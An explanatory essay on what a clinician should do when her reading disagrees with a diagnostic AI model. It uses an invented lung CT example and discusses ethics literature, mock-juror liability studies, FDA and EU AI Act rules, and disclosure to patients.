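A radiologist reads a 60-year-old woman's chest CT scan as normal. A program that analyzes the same images marks a small spot in her left lung as a possible early cancer. Following up a harmless spot would put the patient through another scan and some weeks of worry, but she may die if the spot is cancer and nobody follows it up. The radiologist has to decide what to do and may later have to justify her decision to the patient, her employer or a court.

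Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) begin *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* with a similar case. They group the existing answers into deferring to the model, overruling it, and asking another physician. They object to making any of these a general rule.

Invented numbers make these answers easier to compare. The radiologist reads 950 of 1,000 scans as normal, but 5 of those 950 patients have an early cancer. The model marks a spot in 50 of the 950, including 3 of the 5 with cancer. So she and the model disagree about 50 patients, and she is right about 47 of them.

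### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

In 2021, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch argued that if a model is more accurate than a physician, her duty to follow the evidence requires her to align her verdict with the model's. They feared that this deference would make care less patient-centered. They accepted that a physician's practical know-how might excuse her for departing from the model, but thought she would then have to justify doing so.

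This view has no obvious implication for the CT scan. The radiologist is right in 94% of the disagreements, so she seems to be more reliable than the model and has no duty to defer to it. But if she overrides it every time, three patients with cancer go home untreated, which is much worse than 47 unnecessary scans.

Many guidelines favor letting the clinician overrule the model. Pozzi and colleagues cite the World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the EU's AI Act, all of which call for a person to be able to set a model's output aside. Medical students seem to agree. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students thought the physician's judgment should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm when the two conflicted about treatment, and 8.4% thought the algorithm's should.

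Pozzi and colleagues object that these guidelines let clinicians overrule a model without explaining when they should. A physician who dislikes algorithms could reject good advice and still comply with the guidelines. To illustrate the danger, they cite a 2015 accident at a British theme park, where a person overrode a rollercoaster's computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured. They found little research on similar harm in medicine, though the Kenyan clinicians who dismissed valid alerts may have caused some.

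In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician must get a second opinion from another physician if the model's diagnosis contradicts hers, but need do nothing more if the two diagnoses match. They compare this with breast screening in Germany, where a second expert has to check the first reading.

Kempt and Nagel's argument starts from the purpose of a second opinion. When two physicians disagree, they can ask for each other's reasons, and one may persuade the other or both may see that they need another test. A model won't change its answer in response to a physician's good argument, and it can't share responsibility for a mistake. Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her but dies in an accident before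 they can discuss it. They think she must not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer explain it or answer for it.

The example shows why she shouldn't simply copy the colleague's diagnosis, but it doesn't show that she needs another opinion. If the colleague wrote that the spot looked like cancer, she could order a further scan without deciding whether he was right. The table compares the options for the 50 disagreements, assuming that a second radiologist would want to follow up two of the three cancers and eight of the 47 harmless spots.

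| | Further scans | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist always overrules the model | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second radiologist decides | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Every patient has a further scan | 50 | 3 | 0 |

Asking a colleague is much better than always overruling the model. Compared with scanning everybody, it spares 40 patients a further scan but misses one cancer. By the threshold rule used for CPR, scanning these 40 is worthwhile if finding a cancer early does more than 39 times as much good as an unnecessary scan does harm. Many patients would probably accept that trade-off. Asking a colleague makes more sense when the next step is risky, such as an operation, or when the hospital can't scan everyone.

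Kempt and Nagel also concede, in a short companion essay, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), that a physician could get around their rule by looking at the model's diagnosis first and fitting her own to it, so that no disagreement appears. They suggest both software that responds only after she has entered her diagnosis and an appeal to professional ethics.

### When the model agrees

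In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand object that the rule treats agreement as safe. A physician and a model may agree for different reasons, and both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues add that agreement can make a physician more confident in a mistake, which other researchers call "false confirmation". They conclude that nobody should limit the demand for justification to disagreements without already knowing whether the physician or the model is right.

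In the example, two of the five missed cancers are among the 900 scans that both the radiologist and the model read as normal. Kempt and Nagel's rule does not help these patients. But a second radiologist would have to reread 450 of these scans for each cancer present, compared with about 17 of the scans that the model marked. It is therefore reasonable for a hospital with limited time to check disagreements first, even though agreement does not prove that the reading is right for a particular patient. The hospital could also reread a small random sample of the 900 to estimate how often both were wrong.

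If instead the radiologist suspects a cancer and the model finds nothing, she may feel relieved and drop the matter. But if she still thinks there is a 5% chance of cancer after considering the model's result, that is nearly as high as the 6% among patients whose scans the model marked. The reasons for following up the model's alarms then also apply to her suspicion.

### What is the disagreement about?

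Pozzi and colleagues think a physician should find out why she and the model disagree before deciding what to do. In their main example, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has a history of stomach or bowel bleeding and chronic kidney disease. An imaginary program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs.

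Dr. Parker and the program may disagree for several reasons. The program may rely mainly on the scan, while Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard that he fears another bleed. They may be using the same facts but weighing his earlier bleeding differently. Or the program's recommendation may guard against the clot, while Dr. Parker is more worried about the drug. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might settle on a shorter course of blood thinners, which would follow the program's advice only in part.

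In the CT case, if the radiologist overlooked the spot, she should look at it again. If she saw it and recognized it as a scar, unchanged since a scan five years ago that the model never received, she has a good reason to overrule the model. She and the model may also have detected the same spot but used different cut-offs for calling it abnormal. The choice between those cut-offs depends on which risks deserve a follow-up, and the patient should have a say in that.

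Sometimes neither the clinician nor the model can settle the question from the image. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, an article for health leaders on Canadian law, notes that physicians can't establish from imaging alone whether a lung nodule is cancerous. A later scan may show whether the nodule has grown, which another opinion on the same image can't do.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have a single standard procedure for every kind of disagreement. This is convincing for treatment decisions like Dr. Parker's, where no answer may be plainly right, but less so for a department that reads thousands of scans. Without a default, a tired radiologist will probably just trust either her own reading or the model's. A hospital could set a default, such as following up every spot the model marks, and list the reasons that justify an exception, such as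 an older scan showing the same scar.

A compromise can also be worse than either original plan. A short course of blood thinners carries some risk of bleeding and may protect the patient less from another clot. Whether it suits him depends on those two risks, not on whether it falls between the two recommendations.

### Does the model have to give reasons?

In 2020 Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens described why disagreement with a model is so hard to resolve. In their example, a dermatologist is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, while a model gives about the same probability to another. She could ask a colleague who disagreed what he had noticed, but many models reach their answers in ways nobody can follow. She can't safely compare the two figures either, because models' figures are often too high and a person's 80% may mean something else. So she has to choose between her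 own answer and the model's without good grounds for preferring one.

Grote and Berens say it is tempting to defer to a model, especially for a novice, because the model has usually learned from many experts. They relate this to a philosophical debate about disagreement between equals. On the "Equal Weight View", a person should become less confident when someone equally competent disagrees, while the "Steadfast View" lets her keep her opinion. The Equal Weight View doesn't quite imply deferring, although Grote and Berens take it to favor that. If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 1% and the model puts it at 21%, giving them equal weight yields 11%, which matches neither estimate and is high enough to justify a further scan.

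The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics hold models to a standard that medicine rarely meets. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors often can't explain how they weigh a patient's age against his other illnesses. Good explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they had a plausible theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, which trials eventually disproved.

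London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation. If an opaque model detects more cancers than one that doctors can understand, and has no offsetting disadvantage, a hospital that insists on the simpler model will let patients die. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Critics have turned the phrase around, arguing that doctors may make better use of a less accurate model if they understand it, and that patients may do better as a result. That is possible, but tests of explanations have so far had mixed results.

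In 2021 Durán and Jongsma gave a more general defense of trusting opaque models. They argued that a physician is justified in believing a model's result if the model is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. She can judge its reliability from how well developers have tested it against known answers, whether its results hold up when they vary its assumptions, how it has performed in the past, and what experts think of it.

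They also doubt that explanations alone can solve the problem. If a second program highlights the pixels that supposedly led the model to mark the spot, the radiologist needs a reason to believe that the second program has described the first correctly. An explanation of the second program would need the same kind of support, so at some point she has to rely on testing.

The radiologist can answer most of Grote and Berens's questions about the CT scan with a record of past results. She needs to know how often patients turn out to have cancer when she reads the scan as normal and the model marks a spot. If the answer is 6%, she has enough reason to offer another scan, even if nobody can explain why the model marked the spot. Grote and Berens accept that the right decision would be clear if the physician's and the model's confidence were both well calibrated. Much of the dispute is therefore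 about whether hospitals can get such figures. A model's overall accuracy is not enough, because it includes all the easy scans on which the radiologist and the model agree.

The same 6% would be far too low to justify removing part of a lung, since 47 of every 50 patients would have the operation unnecessarily. A biopsy would probably help more than an explanation of the model's reasoning, because a biopsy gives new evidence about the patient.

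Even so, the model's mark on the image helps the radiologist by showing her where to look, and she may recognize the spot as a blood vessel or a scar.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from knowing how to act on it. In their example, an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both trust the algorithm, but knowing that it is reliable isn't enough to decide which risk to take.

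### Who carries the blame?

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* reports that professional guidance consistently holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI. The article argues that this is hard to defend when clinicians have no realistic way to question the output. In 2024, Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who take the blame for errors that began with a model.

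This is most likely where a clinician has to approve everything a model produces. Suppose a hospital expects a radiologist to sign off 400 of a model's reports in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the images. If she approves a report that misses a cancer, the record shows that a qualified person checked it, although she had little chance of finding the mistake. The hospital chose that pace, and the developer knows far more than she does about when the model fails, so it is hard to see why she should carry all the blame.

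Courts generally compare a doctor with her peers. In Canada, for example, they ask what a reasonable and prudent physician would have done in similar circumstances. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that under this standard a physician may be negligent if she carelessly follows a flawed recommendation, or if she ignores a tool that has become accurate and common enough to be part of normal care.

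The law can give doctors a reason to choose a treatment other than the one they think is best for the patient. A doctor may follow the model's recommendation over the treatment she thinks is probably right, because the model's choice would be easier to defend if the patient came to harm. Where courts strongly favor customary care, she may instead reject a model's unusual recommendation even when she believes it suits the patient better.

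### What mock jurors think

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how ordinary Americans would judge such decisions. Participants read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one, 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

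Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries consist of laypeople. The table shows the average ratings. The article prints one of the German physicians' ratings as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

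| AI advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a physician more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose did not protect her. In 2020, Americans rated her slightly lower for doing so, though in the later groups the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These results count against the fear that malpractice law will stop doctors from following unusual AI advice. If anything, the law may push them to accept whatever the system recommends.

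That pressure looks weaker in the newer study. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the samples may also have differed. In the 2020 experiment, Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, leaving 401 people in one group and 284 in another. They report that the results held when they included everyone.

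In both experiments, participants judged one physician after the harm had occurred. When she rejected the advice, they could infer that following it might have saved the patient. Real jurors have the same hindsight, but they hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together.

Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's legal risk also depends on how likely the treatment is to harm the patient. Suppose that the treatment a model recommends harms 20% of patients and the one she prefers harms 10%. If a court would hold her liable for 30% of the harms after she followed the model and 50% after she rejected it, her risk of liability is 6% for following it and 5% for rejecting it, so the better treatment is also legally safer for her. But if the court would hold her liable for 70% of the harms after she rejected the model, her risk from rejecting it rises to 7%, and the treatment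 that harms twice as many patients becomes the legally safer choice.

An experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025 is closer to the CT case. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. Jurors who were told how often such a system is wrong judged the radiologist less harshly.

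In the CT example, a lawyer could show jurors the model's mark on the spot that the radiologist dismissed. The jurors might not realize that 47 of every 50 such marks are false alarms unless someone told them. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the radiologist a reason to order the further scan, which is probably also best for the patient. But if the model finds nothing and she has a faint suspicion, the threat works against the patient, because the model's result would help to excuse her if she ignored the suspicion and it proved right.

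A written procedure could reduce both problems. If the hospital's policy is to follow up every marked spot unless an older scan explains it, the radiologist can show that she followed a reasonable rule. The policy could also require her to follow up her own suspicions regardless of the model's output. Kempt and Nagel's rule offers similar protection, because two physicians support the final diagnosis.

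### American and European rules

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the US legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it. A program that suggests a drug and shows the patient's relevant test results and the guideline behind the suggestion might qualify.

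The CT program can't qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its recommendations, because the exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on programs that give a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against them if only one option is medically appropriate and they meet the other conditions.

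This rule assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will do so well enough to catch mistakes. The physicians who checked CORA's citations often missed them. The ability to check is worth requiring, but it doesn't show how much clinicians will rely on a tool.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this, since physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still did much worse when they received flawed advice.

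These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, so it applies to most diagnostic software. Neither Article 14 nor the American exemption specifies whose reading the radiologist should follow or who is liable if she is wrong.

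### Should the patient know?

Doctors don't usually tell patients which software helped them read a scan, and ethicists disagree about whether AI should be an exception. Grote and Berens worry that if nobody can explain a model's recommendation or how certain it is, the patient may lack information she needs to give informed consent. Durán and Jongsma reply that a physician has to explain the treatments and what they would mean for the patient, and can do so without explaining the algorithm.

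Joshua Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, argues that they have no general obligation to do so. He warns that disclosure could harm patients by making it easier for clinicians and developers to avoid responsibility. A doctor might feel that a patient who agreed to the use of AI had also accepted its mistakes. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, argue that disclosure should depend on how much harm a tool could do and whether patients could act on the information. On that view, a hospital doesn't need to tell patients about a program that sorts its mail, but it should probably tell them if a chatbot is answering their medical questions.

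Disclosing a disagreement is harder, because it may frighten the patient. One patient panel discussed six imagined consultations in which a clinician used AI. Its members said they would not know whom to trust if the clinician and the AI disagreed, and might also lose confidence in the clinician. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients can't reasonably be asked to choose between a physician and a model when they are not equipped to judge either. About 30% of the German medical students nevertheless thought the patient should choose which to follow.

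The radiologist can tell her patient about the disagreement without asking the patient to settle it. She could say that a computer program marked a small spot, that she thinks it is harmless, and that about 6 in 100 patients in this position turn out to have cancer. She could then offer another scan in a few weeks and explain its drawbacks. The patient needs to know about the spot to decide whether a 6% chance of cancer justifies another scan, but she doesn't need to know whether the radiologist or the program reads scans better.
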